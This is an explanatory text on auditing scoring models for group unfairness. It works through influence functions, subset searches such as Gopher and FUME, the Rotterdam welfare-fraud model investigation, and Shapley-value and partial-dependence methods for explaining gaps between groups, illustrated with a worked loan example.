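Here ΔG is the change in the group gap G after the developer removes record z from the n training records. The model's fitted weights are θ, and the loss L measures how badly the model predicts a record. The gradient ∇ describes how fast a quantity changes as the weights change.

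In the loan formula, for example, years at the address account for 60 points of the 68-point gap between the groups' mean scores, because the groups differ by four years on average and each year is worth 15 points. Suppose the lender refits only this weight, measuring years as a difference from the average. It gives every past borrower a target score based on how much of the loan they repaid, and the loss is half the squared difference between the target and the predicted score. Record z belongs to someone who had lived at their address six years longer than average and whose target was 50 points above the prediction.

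| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | The share of one record in the average loss | 1/1,000 |
| ∇G(θ) | How much the gap grows if a year is worth one more point | 4 |
| H | The Hessian, or curvature: how sharply the average loss rises as the weight moves away from its fitted value | 10 |
| ∇L(z, θ) | How fast the loss on record z changes as the weight increases | −50 × 6 = −300 |

The estimate is 1/1,000 × 4 × 1/10 × (−300) = −0.12, so removing the record would narrow the gap by about 0.12 points. Refitting the weight without the record gives the same result to two decimal places.

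The formula works because fitting stops where the average loss is lowest. At that point, some records would be predicted better with a higher weight and others with a lower one, and these pulls cancel out. Record z pulls the weight upwards, since the model underestimated someone with a long stay at their address. Without z, the remaining pulls no longer balance, and the weight falls until they do. Dividing z's pull by the curvature gives how far the weight falls, here 0.03 points per year. Multiplying this change in weight by the gradient of the gap gives the change in the gap.

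With several weights, each gradient is a list with one number per weight. For the full loan formula, ∇G is 2 for income, 4 for years at the address and 0 for late payments, the differences between the groups' means. H becomes a square table that also shows how the weights affect one another, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by it. The raised T, for "transposed", means the last step multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the products.

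A developer can calculate H once and then rank every record by its influence. If the gap is positive, a negative influence means removing the record would make the model fairer by the chosen measure. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same interpretation of the sign.

### When the estimate is unreliable

The calculation assumes that the loss is a smooth function with a single lowest point. The gap has to be smooth too, but an approval rate jumps whenever someone's score crosses the cut-off. Developers therefore replace the gap in approval rates with a smooth quantity, such as the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

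Even when these conditions hold, the estimate is accurate only for small changes to the data. Suppose the lender removes 100 borrowers exactly like z. Adding up their individual influences predicts that the gap will shrink by 12 points, but refitting the weight without them shrinks it by almost 19. Because their stays were unusual, these borrowers supplied more than a third of the evidence about the weight. The remaining records constrain the weight less, so it moves further than the sum predicts.

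In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is by removing groups of similar records and retraining six models. In the harder cases, the summed influences ranked the groups little better than chance. Adding a term for the joint effect of each pair of records improved the rank correlation with the true effects by up to 0.67. The experiments measured prediction error on images and other standard data, so they do not show how much the correction would help with gaps between groups of people.

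Neural networks are also difficult because their loss can have many low points. In an experiment on Adult, *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* reports that even a more precise version of the formula greatly underestimated the effect of removing groups of records from a neural network's training data. The calculations can also be slow. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, tried four influence methods on a small set of student records. The fastest took just under an hour to explain one prediction, and the slowest took about 70 hours.

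*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cautions against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially when the consequences are serious. Retraining the model without the suspected records is a simple check, and it is practical once a developer has narrowed the search to a few candidates.

### Finding the records responsible for a gap

A list of influential records is hard to interpret. If the faults in a data set are systematic, a description such as "unmarried women who own a house" is more useful, because someone can investigate how the data on these people came about. Romila Pradhan and colleagues developed Gopher, a system that searches for such descriptions, and described it in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*.

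Gopher scores each subset of the training data by its causal responsibility:

responsibility = (gap before removal − gap after removal) / gap before removal

If removing a subset reduced the lender's gap from 68 points to 34, the subset's responsibility would be 0.5. Gopher then divides the responsibility by the subset's share of the records, so a small subset ranks above a large one with the same effect.

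Trying every possible subset would take too long, so Gopher builds them gradually. It starts with single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and discards those that cover too few records, for example less than 5%. Next it combines the remaining conditions in pairs, then in threes, and so on. It uses influence functions to estimate each combination's responsibility, and keeps the combination only if the estimate is higher than those for both of its parts. At the end, Gopher skips any subset that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one.

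In the German credit data, a logistic regression favoured older people. Gopher's top subset was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the records. Retraining the model without these records reduced the gap in predicted outcomes by 55%. The top subsets mostly contained older people labelled "good risk", so deleting them weakened the link between age and the outcome.

Deleting creditworthy older people narrows the gap even if every one of them repaid, so this result does not mean that the labels were wrong, and someone still has to investigate the records. Gopher can help by looking for ways to reduce the gap by changing a subset instead of deleting it. In Adult, changing the marital status of divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over to "married" reduced the gap by about 14%, slightly more than deleting those people did. That points to marital status as the field to examine,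 which is consistent with the known fault in the income data.

Gopher relies on influence functions, which do not work for models made of decision trees because a tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, so its predictions change in steps. Surve and Pradhan extended the search to these models with FUME. It uses machine unlearning, a set of techniques for updating a trained model as if certain records had never been in its data.

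FUME's results on the German credit data were quite different from Gopher's. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the top subset consisted of people with an overdrawn account and many dependants. This group also made up 5% of the records, but removing it reduced the age gap by 98%. Both experiments compared predictions for older and younger people, so the records identified as the source of a gap can depend on the model and the search method. Surve and Pradhan also found different subsets when they changed the fairness measure.

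Percentages this high are easier to reach in a data set of 1,000 people, where a few changed predictions can close much of the gap. In census data on about 140,000 Californians, removing the best subset of between 5% and 15% of the records reduced the income model's gender gap by 27%. FUME had to remove more than 30% of the records to reduce it by around 70%.

Sometimes the subset clearly should not be deleted. In data on people stopped by the New York police, removing the records of women, about 6.5% of the total, eliminated the racial gap in predictions of who would be frisked. Surve and Pradhan attribute this to a correlation between sex and race, which is no reason to think the women's records were faulty.

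### Changing weights and labels

Deleting records also throws away information. *IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how each record affects the predictions for each group, then weights the records accordingly in training. A record that contributes to the gap between groups can count for less without being deleted.

If a developer suspects biased labels, it makes more sense to change the labels than to remove people from the training data. Kim and colleagues look for a "counterfactual dataset", a version of the training data with a few labels changed so that a model trained on it makes the opposite prediction for a particular person. Their method ranks the labels by their likely effect on that prediction, changes the top ones and retrains the model to see whether the prediction flips.

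In many cases, changing one training label is enough to reverse a person's prediction. Kim and colleagues tried every permitted single-label change for 182 people in the German credit data and found that 38 of them could have received the opposite prediction. Their method also found all 38. In the COMPAS data, it changed the predictions for 27 of 200 people by altering at most 0.1% of the labels.

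This would give someone refused a loan a reason to ask how the lender recorded the decisive cases. It would not show that the refusal was unfair, because those labels could be correct and a favourable decision can be just as sensitive to a single label. The method also requires the full training data and the ability to retrain the model.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Journalists came unusually close to this level of access in Rotterdam, where about 30,000 people receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to estimate how likely each recipient was to be breaking the rules. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 predictors, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they examined the model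 for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

About 1,000 people with the highest scores were investigated each year. Some had to submit documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. According to an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits.

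The journalists asked governments across Europe for the data and code behind similar models, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each predictor instead. But it had accidentally included the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the charts' source code. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), the public didn't get a full picture of the model until six years after its introduction.

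The training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, each labelled by whether it had found fraud. The city had chosen some at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The data also included people the model had selected, so its earlier selections influenced what later versions learned. About half of the people in the training data were labelled as fraud cases, compared with 21% in a random sample of welfare recipients.

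Braun and colleagues explain how this can create a false pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of women and 20% of men break the rules, and that investigators find violations in 60% of cases that start with a tip but only 20% of random checks. If tips prompted 200 of 300 investigations of women but only 100 of 300 investigations of men, and the rest were random checks, 140 women and 100 men would have a fraud label. A model trained on these cases would rate women as the greater risk. The journalists do not know which groups this affected in Rotterdam, but they consider such distortions very likely.

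People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, but the training data contained only 52 of them, whereas a representative data set of the same size would have included around 880. Age was still the most important predictor by far, and younger people received higher scores. Changing only a person's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56.

Caseworkers were also less likely to write comments about people with poor Dutch, for instance on their attitude. In one profile that the journalists tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score. Many people had the language code "0", which the city admitted it did not understand, and they too were more likely than average to get a high score.

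To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the journalists made copies of the training data and changed that characteristic for everyone. For example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in another. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data.

| Profile | Compared with | Likelihood of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 times as high |
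| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 times as high |
| Mothers with money problems | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times as high |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 times as high |

These comparisons show that the model treated the characteristics themselves as signs of risk, but they don't show whether this was wrong. The journalists had no fraud labels, so they could not compare error rates or check whether a given score meant the same thing for different groups. Some of the altered records may also describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. Tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

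The case for the model was weak anyway. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50% more accurate at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021. The model's code included a script to test whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. It said that other internal tests had found bias, and that it had changed the predictors four times but failed to remove the bias.

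The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that its language predictors were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It asked the journalists to delete the training data and said it was working on a new model that would be transparent and easy to explain, but declined to share any details.

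## What does predictor importance reveal about the whole model?

Age was the most important predictor in Rotterdam's fraud model. Global explanations often include statements like this, but "important" can mean either that a predictor changes the scores a lot or that the model would make worse predictions without it. For the same model, one method may give a protected attribute no importance while another gives it high importance.

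### Coefficients

The fixed weights in the loan formula are called coefficients. Late payments have the largest coefficient, but a coefficient's size depends on the unit in which its predictor is measured. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of thousands, income's coefficient would shrink from 4 to 0.004, but every score would stay the same.

Multiplying each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation solves this problem. The standard deviation measures how widely the predictor's values spread around the mean, so the product is roughly the number of points by which the predictor moves a typical applicant's score up or down.

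| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard deviation among applicants | Coefficient × spread (ignoring the sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Income (thousands) | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Late payments | −40 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Group | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An auditor can see from this ranking that length of residence affects the scores more than late payments do, which is odd for a model of repayment. If the auditor then compares length of residence between groups, they will find that it is shorter in group B.

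The zero for group is correct, because the formula does not use group. But it gives no information about the 68-point gap between the groups' mean scores. The calculation uses only the coefficients and each predictor's spread among all applicants, so the table would look the same if A and B had identical records and no gap.

Bücker and colleagues explain that lenders still favour logistic regression partly because its score is a sum of the predictors' effects, which auditors know how to interpret. A random forest or a neural network has no single coefficient for each predictor, so an auditor has to measure each predictor's importance by experimenting with the model.

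### Permutation importance

One such experiment is to scramble a predictor and see how much worse the model gets. The auditor measures the model's average error on test cases, shuffles the values of one predictor so that everyone receives some other person's value, and measures the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio called model reliance:

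model reliance = average error after shuffling / average error before shuffling

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the predictor, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles.

Suppose the lender tests the formula on cases with known target scores and the average squared error is 3,600, a typical error of 60 points. Shuffling years at the address changes each score by 15 times the difference between two people's stays. The square of this change averages 2 × 60² = 7,200, where the 2 appears because both people's stays vary. If the formula's original errors are unrelated to the predictors, the average squared error rises to 10,800, so the model reliance is 10,800 / 3,600 = 3. The same calculation gives 1.9 for income, 1.4 for late payments and 1 for group.

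The order matches the previous table, but permutation importance also depends on the recorded outcomes. If the labels were biased against group B, a predictor that helps identify its members would make the model look more accurate, and shuffling it would raise the error. The predictor would then appear important partly because it reproduces the bias.

### Partial dependence plots

A ranking does not show whether a predictor raises or lowers the score, or at which values it matters. A partial dependence plot does. To draw one for years at the address, the auditor gives every applicant the same number of years, leaves their other entries alone and averages the scores, then repeats this for other numbers of years:

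PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other entries of person i)

Here f is the model, v is the chosen value, and the sum runs over all n people. For the loan formula, the average score is 416 at zero years, 506 at six and 566 at ten, so the plot is a straight line. The plot for a more flexible model might drop steeply below two years, and the lender could ask whether that penalises recent immigrants. The journalists in Rotterdam made a similar comparison by changing one characteristic in every record.

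Because the plot shows an average, it can hide unequal treatment. A model might deduct 80 points per late payment in neighbourhoods where mostly members of group B live, and nothing elsewhere. If half the applicants live in each kind of neighbourhood, the average deduction is 40 points, the same as in the loan formula. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each person, would show the difference, because half the curves would slope steeply and half would be flat.

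### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a scoring model, the predictors are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average, reveals the person's predictors one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Since the change can depend on what is already known, the calculation averages over every possible order:

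φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of predictor i, and M is the number of predictors. The sum runs over the M! orders in which the predictors could appear. In each order, S is the set of predictors that come before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the predictors in S are known.

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown predictors, and two methods are common. Marginal Shapley values use values from people chosen at random from the whole data set, while conditional Shapley values use values from people who match on the known predictors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods, calling them "interventional" and "observational" respectively.

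In this example, an applicant from group B has lived at their address for four years. To keep the calculation simple, we assume everyone has an average income and an average number of late payments, so only years at the address and group vary.

| What is known | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 506 | 506 |
| Group only | 506 | 476 |
| Years only | 476 | 476 |
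| Both | 476 | 476 |

The marginal version gives years a value of −30 and group a value of 0, whichever comes first. In a linear model like this one, a predictor's marginal value is always its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the mean, which for years is 15 × (4 − 6) = −30.

In the conditional version, learning that someone belongs to group B lowers the expected score by 30 points, because members of B have lived at their addresses for four years on average. Whichever of group and years comes first gets the full −30 points and the other gets 0, so averaging the two orders gives each −15.

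With many predictors, it is impractical to go through every possible set S, so software usually relies on samples or on shortcuts for particular types of model. The home-loan data that Bücker and colleagues used has 23 predictors and therefore more than eight million possible sets.

### From single cases to a global ranking

A Shapley value concerns one person's score. To rank predictors for the whole model, an auditor calculates the values for many people, drops the minus signs and takes the average:

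importance of predictor i = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ|

Predictor importance must use the absolute marginal values. In the loan formula, the marginal values of applicants with long and short stays cancel out, so keeping the signs would give every predictor an average of zero.

Ranking predictors by importance can reveal that a model relies too heavily on one of them. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a model to predict credit card defaults and found from its ranking that the customer's most recent repayment status was too dominant. The model often wrongly predicted default for customers whose latest payment was late, and often missed defaults by customers whose latest payment was on time. They conclude that the model is explainable but probably not trustworthy.

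### What a proxy is assigned

The choice between marginal and conditional values determines whether group appears in the lender's ranking. In the two-predictor example, group has a conditional value of −15 for everyone in B and +15 for everyone in A, so its importance is 15 instead of the zero it has with marginal values. A conditional ranking can therefore show that scores depend on group membership even though the formula does not use it.

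Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had no importance in the marginal version but some in the conditional version, because it is correlated with predictors the model uses. Those predictors were less important in the conditional version than in the marginal one.

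But a conditional value cannot distinguish direct use of an attribute from use of a proxy. If everybody in group A had lived at their address for exactly eight years and everybody in group B for exactly four, a formula that awarded points for years at the address and one that awarded the same points for belonging to A would produce identical scores and identical conditional values. Marginal values would differ between the two formulas, but calculating them involves combinations that do not occur in the data, such as a member of B with eight years at the address. A complicated model can give strange scores to such combinations.

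Chen and colleagues recommend choosing between marginal and conditional values according to purpose. They found marginal values more useful for someone who wants to change a lender's decision. They trained a default model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's predictors both ways and replaced up to ten of the top predictors with their averages. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more, because the conditional ranking sometimes pointed to predictors that the model hardly used. They consider conditional values a possible tool for finding a hidden link with a protected attribute, but note that simply checking correlations can also work. The choice is still controversial, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness test on census data with both versions.

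### How correlated predictors share or swap importance

Importance can also shift between two predictors that the model uses. Suppose the lender adds the age of the applicant's oldest bank account to its data, and this always equals the applicant's years at the address. A formula that gives 7.5 points per year for each predictor would produce the same scores as the original formula, which gives 15 points per year at the address. Coefficient times spread would then be 30 for each of the two, below the 40 for income. Years at the address, the suspicious predictor, would drop from first place to joint second, even though the lender would treat applicants exactly as before.

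Equally, a formula could award all 15 points to the bank account and none to the address. The scores would again be the same, but years at the address would have no importance. Real predictors rarely match this closely, but Fisher and colleagues stress that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They therefore propose reporting a range:

[lowest model reliance, highest model reliance]

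The range of importance values covers all models of a chosen type whose error is at most a small amount above that of a reference model. If even the highest value for a predictor is close to 1, no accurate model of that type needs to rely on it much. If the range is wide, a developer could choose an accurate model that relies less on the predictor.

Correlation also makes it risky to delete predictors based on their rank. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which draws on a larger study of consumer lending by the research organisation FinRegLab, found that dropping predictors flagged as drivers of disparities did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions much worse. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better.

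Removing the protected attribute can change the role of the remaining predictors. Suppose biased labels put the target scores of group B 60 points below those of group A, and length of stay in years makes no difference within either group. A model that uses both predictors gives length of stay a coefficient of zero. If the developer removes group and refits the model, the coefficient for length of stay becomes 3.75, because a short stay now helps to identify members of B. People in A with short stays also lose points. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying fairness and explainability in supervised learning*, used Shapley values to show that even training methods designed for fairness can induce discrimination through associated predictors in this way. They propose removing the protected attribute's influence while preserving the influence the other predictors had before its removal.

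### Surrogate models

An auditor can build a simple model that imitates a black box instead of ranking the black box's predictors. The auditor collects the black box's scores for many cases and fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to those scores instead of to the real outcomes. The tree serves as a rough flowchart of the black box.

Hall and colleagues tried this on artificial data from a known formula in which the effect of some predictors depended on the values of others. They trained a complex model on the data and fitted a surrogate tree to its predictions. The tree showed the known combinations, and partial dependence and individual curves confirmed them. Hall and colleagues recommend this cross-check because surrogates are usually crude approximations. In another of their examples, a linear surrogate for customers with late payments reproduced 73% of the variation in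 the original model's predictions. A surrogate that leaves out the other 27% could easily miss an unfair rule that affects only a few people.

Surrogates are attractive to outsiders, who may have scores but not the model or all of its inputs. Suppose a journalist knows the score, income, late payments and group of many loan applicants, but not how long they have lived at their addresses. If length of stay is unrelated to income and late payments within each group, a linear surrogate will show a 60-point penalty for belonging to group B. The disadvantage is real, because group B applicants have lived at their addresses for four fewer years on average and each year is worth 15 points, but the journalist could wrongly conclude that the lender's formula uses group.

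Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by fitting flexible surrogate models that predicted defendants' COMPAS scores from the Broward County records. They then calculated how much the accurate surrogates could rely on race and sex. In these surrogates, shuffling both attributes raised the error by at most 56%. They conclude that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate surrogates relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. It is compatible with the unequal error rates that ProPublica found, since a score can depend mainly on criminal history and still flag Black defendants more often.

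### Does low importance mean that a model is fair?

Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023), in *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, used the importance of race to choose between models. They took 157,269 mortgage applications from New York in 2017, about 8% of them from Black applicants, and trained models to predict which ones lenders had declined. Race was one of seven predictors. In a logistic regression, the odds of being declined were 43% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same values for the other predictors, and race accounted for about 33% of total importance. In a random forest, which predicted at least as well, race accounted for only 4%. Agarwal and colleagues called the random forest "ethically preferable".

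However, they did not compare how often the two models refused Black and white applicants. Their importance measure is also unreliable because it adds up Shapley values without dropping the minus signs, so positive and negative values can cancel out. For example, the type of loan had the fourth-largest coefficient in the logistic regression and ranked second on another importance measure, but its Shapley total was almost zero. The same could have happened with race in the random forest.

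It is also unclear what outcome the models predict. The paper describes its data as covering loans that lenders made and applications that were "approved but not accepted". That label normally means the lender agreed to the loan and the applicant did not take it. If so, the models partly or wholly predict applicants' choices instead of lenders' refusals.

In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan tested whether the result held for loans of different sizes. They split the same applications at the median loan amount and trained new models on each half.

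| Share of importance assigned to race | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

Race was the least important predictor in the random forest for all loans, but by far the most important in the random forest for larger loans. Giudici and Neelakantan see this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears when the subgroups are combined. Babaei, Giudici and Neelakantan (2025) reached the same conclusion in a later journal article.

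The 91% comes from a separate model trained only on larger loans, so it does not show how the random forest for all loans treats people who want to borrow a lot. To learn that, an auditor would have to average the random forest's Shapley values over those applicants alone. The study also adds up signed values, which can cancel out. Still, it shows why a low average for race is not enough to clear a model, because the average could hide a strong effect on some applicants.

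*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, September 2026) compared these conflicting results and tested whether prediction errors had the same distribution for minority and majority applicants. The test used 446,902 New York applications from 2017. Race was left out of the predictors, so its marginal importance was zero. A logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network all failed the test.

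The random forest came closest to passing, which gives some support to Agarwal and colleagues' preference for it. But its predicted refusal rate was 21 percentage points higher for minority applicants, compared with 1.5 points higher for the logistic regression. The logistic regression predicted very few refusals for anyone, but its relative disparity was larger, with a refusal rate 11 times as high for minority applicants, compared with 1.7 times for the random forest. So the three studies do not settle which model is fairer.

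Atif and Giudici also removed predictors one at a time and retrained the models, but the difference in errors remained significant in every case they report. They conclude that the unfairness lies in the data and not in any one model or predictor. However, their test cannot prove discrimination. Their figures imply that lenders refused about 31% of minority applicants and 17% of majority applicants. Outcomes are harder to predict when the probability of refusal is closer to 50%, so even a well-calibrated model would make larger errors for minority applicants.

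*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) gives a simpler example of low importance alongside a large disparity. The tool it describes is a code editor add-on that checks a data set for fairness problems by training its own neural network on it. On the Adult census data, education had a Shapley importance of 0.891, age 0.690, marital status 0.688 and race just 0.010. Even so, the network predicted a high income for one racial group at only 56% of the other group's rate.

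Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affected the predictions through correlated predictors. This is plausible, but they did not test which predictors were responsible. An accurate model would also reproduce any racial difference in the recorded incomes. The result comes from the tool's own network, and a different model trained on the same data might behave differently.

Low importance can be misleading even without proxies, because a global ranking averages over everyone. Suppose only 5% of the lender's applicants belonged to group B and the formula deducted 40 points from each of them for their group. The marginal Shapley value of group would be −38 for members of B and +2 for everyone else. Its importance would be 0.05 × 38 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.8 points, probably the lowest in the ranking, even though each member of B would lose as many points for their group as an applicant loses for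 a late payment.

Low marginal importance is therefore evidence only that the model makes little direct use of a protected attribute on average. High importance does not prove unfairness either, because a risk score that includes sex can be fairer to women than one that leaves it out, as it was in the Broward County data. To explain why two groups receive different scores, an auditor has to divide the gap in scores among the predictors.

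## Which predictors produce the gap between groups?

Ranking the invented lender's predictors by importance put years at the address first, income second and late payments third. That ranking describes what moves individual scores. Group A's mean score is 68 points higher than group B's, and an auditor has to explain that gap separately.

For the loan formula, this takes one multiplication per predictor:

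contribution to the gap = coefficient × (mean of group A − mean of group B)

| Predictor | Coefficient | Mean of A − mean of B | Contribution to the gap | Importance (coefficient × spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Years at address | 15 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Late payments | −40 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | | | 68 | |

A late payment lowers any applicant's score by 40 points, but late payments contribute nothing to the gap because both groups average 0.5 of them. A contribution can also be negative: if group B averaged 0.3 late payments, the contribution would be −40 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −8, and the gap would shrink to 60 points.

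### Comparing average attributions

A random forest or neural network has no coefficients to multiply, but an auditor can use Shapley values instead. A person's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the average score. The gap between two groups' mean scores is therefore the sum of the differences between their mean Shapley values:

gap = Σ (mean of φᵢ in group A − mean of φᵢ in group B)

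The mean marginal Shapley value for years at the address is +30 in group A and −30 in group B, again a difference of 60 points. Conditional Shapley values would attribute some of those points to group membership instead.

Scott Lundberg, who developed the SHAP software for calculating Shapley values, tried this decomposition on simulated loan applicants in 2020. When he made women's reported incomes too low, the model gave men and women different scores, and the decomposition attributed the difference to income. He then left some of the women's defaults out of the training data instead. No gap appeared, because none of the predictors was related to sex, so the model could not learn the false pattern. A gap appeared only when he added a predictor related to sex but not to default, and the decomposition attributed the gap to that predictor.

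In this last simulation, the decomposition correctly identified the proxy, but the error was in the recorded defaults. An auditor who looked only at that predictor could miss that error.

### Gaps in approval rates

Applicants care more about approvals than about mean scores, and the gap in approval rates can have a different explanation from the gap in mean scores. In the loan example, the lender approves 71% of group A and 35% of group B, a gap of 36 percentage points. Suppose that the predictors are unrelated to one another within each group and have roughly bell-shaped distributions. The auditor can then give everyone the average value of one predictor and see how approval rates change. The auditor leaves late payments unchanged because they are equally common in both groups.

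| Predictors switched on | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor years | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Income only | 58% | 52% | 6 |
| Years only | 73% | 34% | 39 |
| Both | 71% | 35% | 36 |

Income adds 6 points to the approval gap if the auditor switches it on first, but removes 3 if years at the address is already on. It can narrow the gap because incomes vary widely within both groups, which lifts some members of B over the cut-off and pushes some members of A below it. Averaging the two orders gives income a Shapley value of 1.5 points and years at the address 34.5. Income therefore accounts for 4% of the gap in approvals, compared with 12% of the gap in mean scores.

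In this calculation, the predictors are still the players, but the payoff they share is a measure of unfairness. According to Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, Begley and colleagues (2020) and Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024) proposed explaining unfairness with Shapley values. The 2024 method works with several fairness criteria. An auditor studying separation, for example, could divide the difference between men's and women's true positive rates among the predictors.

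### Two-stage Shapley values

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add a step that treats the groups as the players. Their method first divides a measure, such as the approval rate, between groups A and B, then divides each group's share among the predictors.

The first stage compares each approval rate with a baseline, which in the loan example is the 60% of applicants who would repay. This gives v(A) = 71/60 = 1.18 for group A, v(B) = 35/60 = 0.58 for group B and v(all) = 53/60 = 0.88 for everyone. With two groups, the Shapley formula reduces to:

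share of A = ½ × [v(all) + v(A) − v(B)] = 0.74

share of B = ½ × [v(all) + v(B) − v(A)] = 0.14

The shares differ by 0.60, which is the 36-point gap divided by the 60% baseline. With two groups, the first stage therefore adds no information beyond the approval rates.

The second stage is more informative because it shows how a predictor affects each group separately. A predictor might raise approvals in both groups but more in A, so weakening its influence would narrow the gap by reducing approvals in both. Or it might raise approvals in A and lower them in B. In the table above, when years at the address is switched on after income, approvals rise from 58% to 71% in A and fall from 52% to 35% in B. Reducing its weight could therefore help group B, which the single figure of 34.5 points does not show.

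Looking at predictors separately can also reveal effects that cancel out. A model can approve men and women at equal rates even though one predictor favours men and another favours women by the same amount.

Exact Shapley values take a long time to compute when there are many predictors. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues therefore also use four related ways of dividing a payoff, one of which is much faster, and classify a predictor as unfair if most of the five methods agree. They also derive a significance test for whether a predictor's contribution differs between the groups. The test took less time than the bootstrap, which recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the data, and gave consistent results.

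All five versions of the method detected unfairness when tested on the Adult census records with men and women as the groups. Most indicated that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

The result for marital status is surprising because the known fault in Adult's income figures exaggerates the earnings of married men. A developer would be wise to check that result with another method before changing the model. The result for working hours may not indicate unfairness, because longer hours are a plausible reason for higher income. A significance test can show that a contribution is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is unjustified.

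### The fairness partial dependence plot

Hurlin and colleagues start with a test of whether there is a gap to explain. For approval rates, it is the standard chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers of approvals and refusals with those expected if both groups had the same approval rate:

F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The invented lender approves 710 people in A and 350 in B, while equal treatment would mean 530 in each. F is 260, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for rejecting fairness. If the lender had tested only ten people per group and approved seven in A and four in B, F would be 1.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance. For other criteria, the auditor runs the comparison within classes of applicants and adds up the results. Separation, for example, requires one comparison among repayers and another among defaulters.

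The fairness partial dependence plot shows how this test result changes with one predictor. Like an ordinary partial dependence plot, it sets that predictor to the same value for every applicant, but it records F instead of the average score. If F drops below the threshold at any value, the predictor is called a "candidate variable", a possible source of the unfairness.

Hurlin and colleagues applied this to the German credit records, which contain 310 women and 690 men. They trained six types of model without gender as a predictor. Most passed the fairness tests, but a neural network failed the test for equal approval rates. One decision tree passed, but a second, built by the same procedure with slightly different settings, failed almost every test.

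The plots for the second tree showed six predictors that might produce the gap: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly related to gender or default, but Hurlin and colleagues explain that fixing the value of one predictor can break up a combination of predictors that acts as a proxy for gender.

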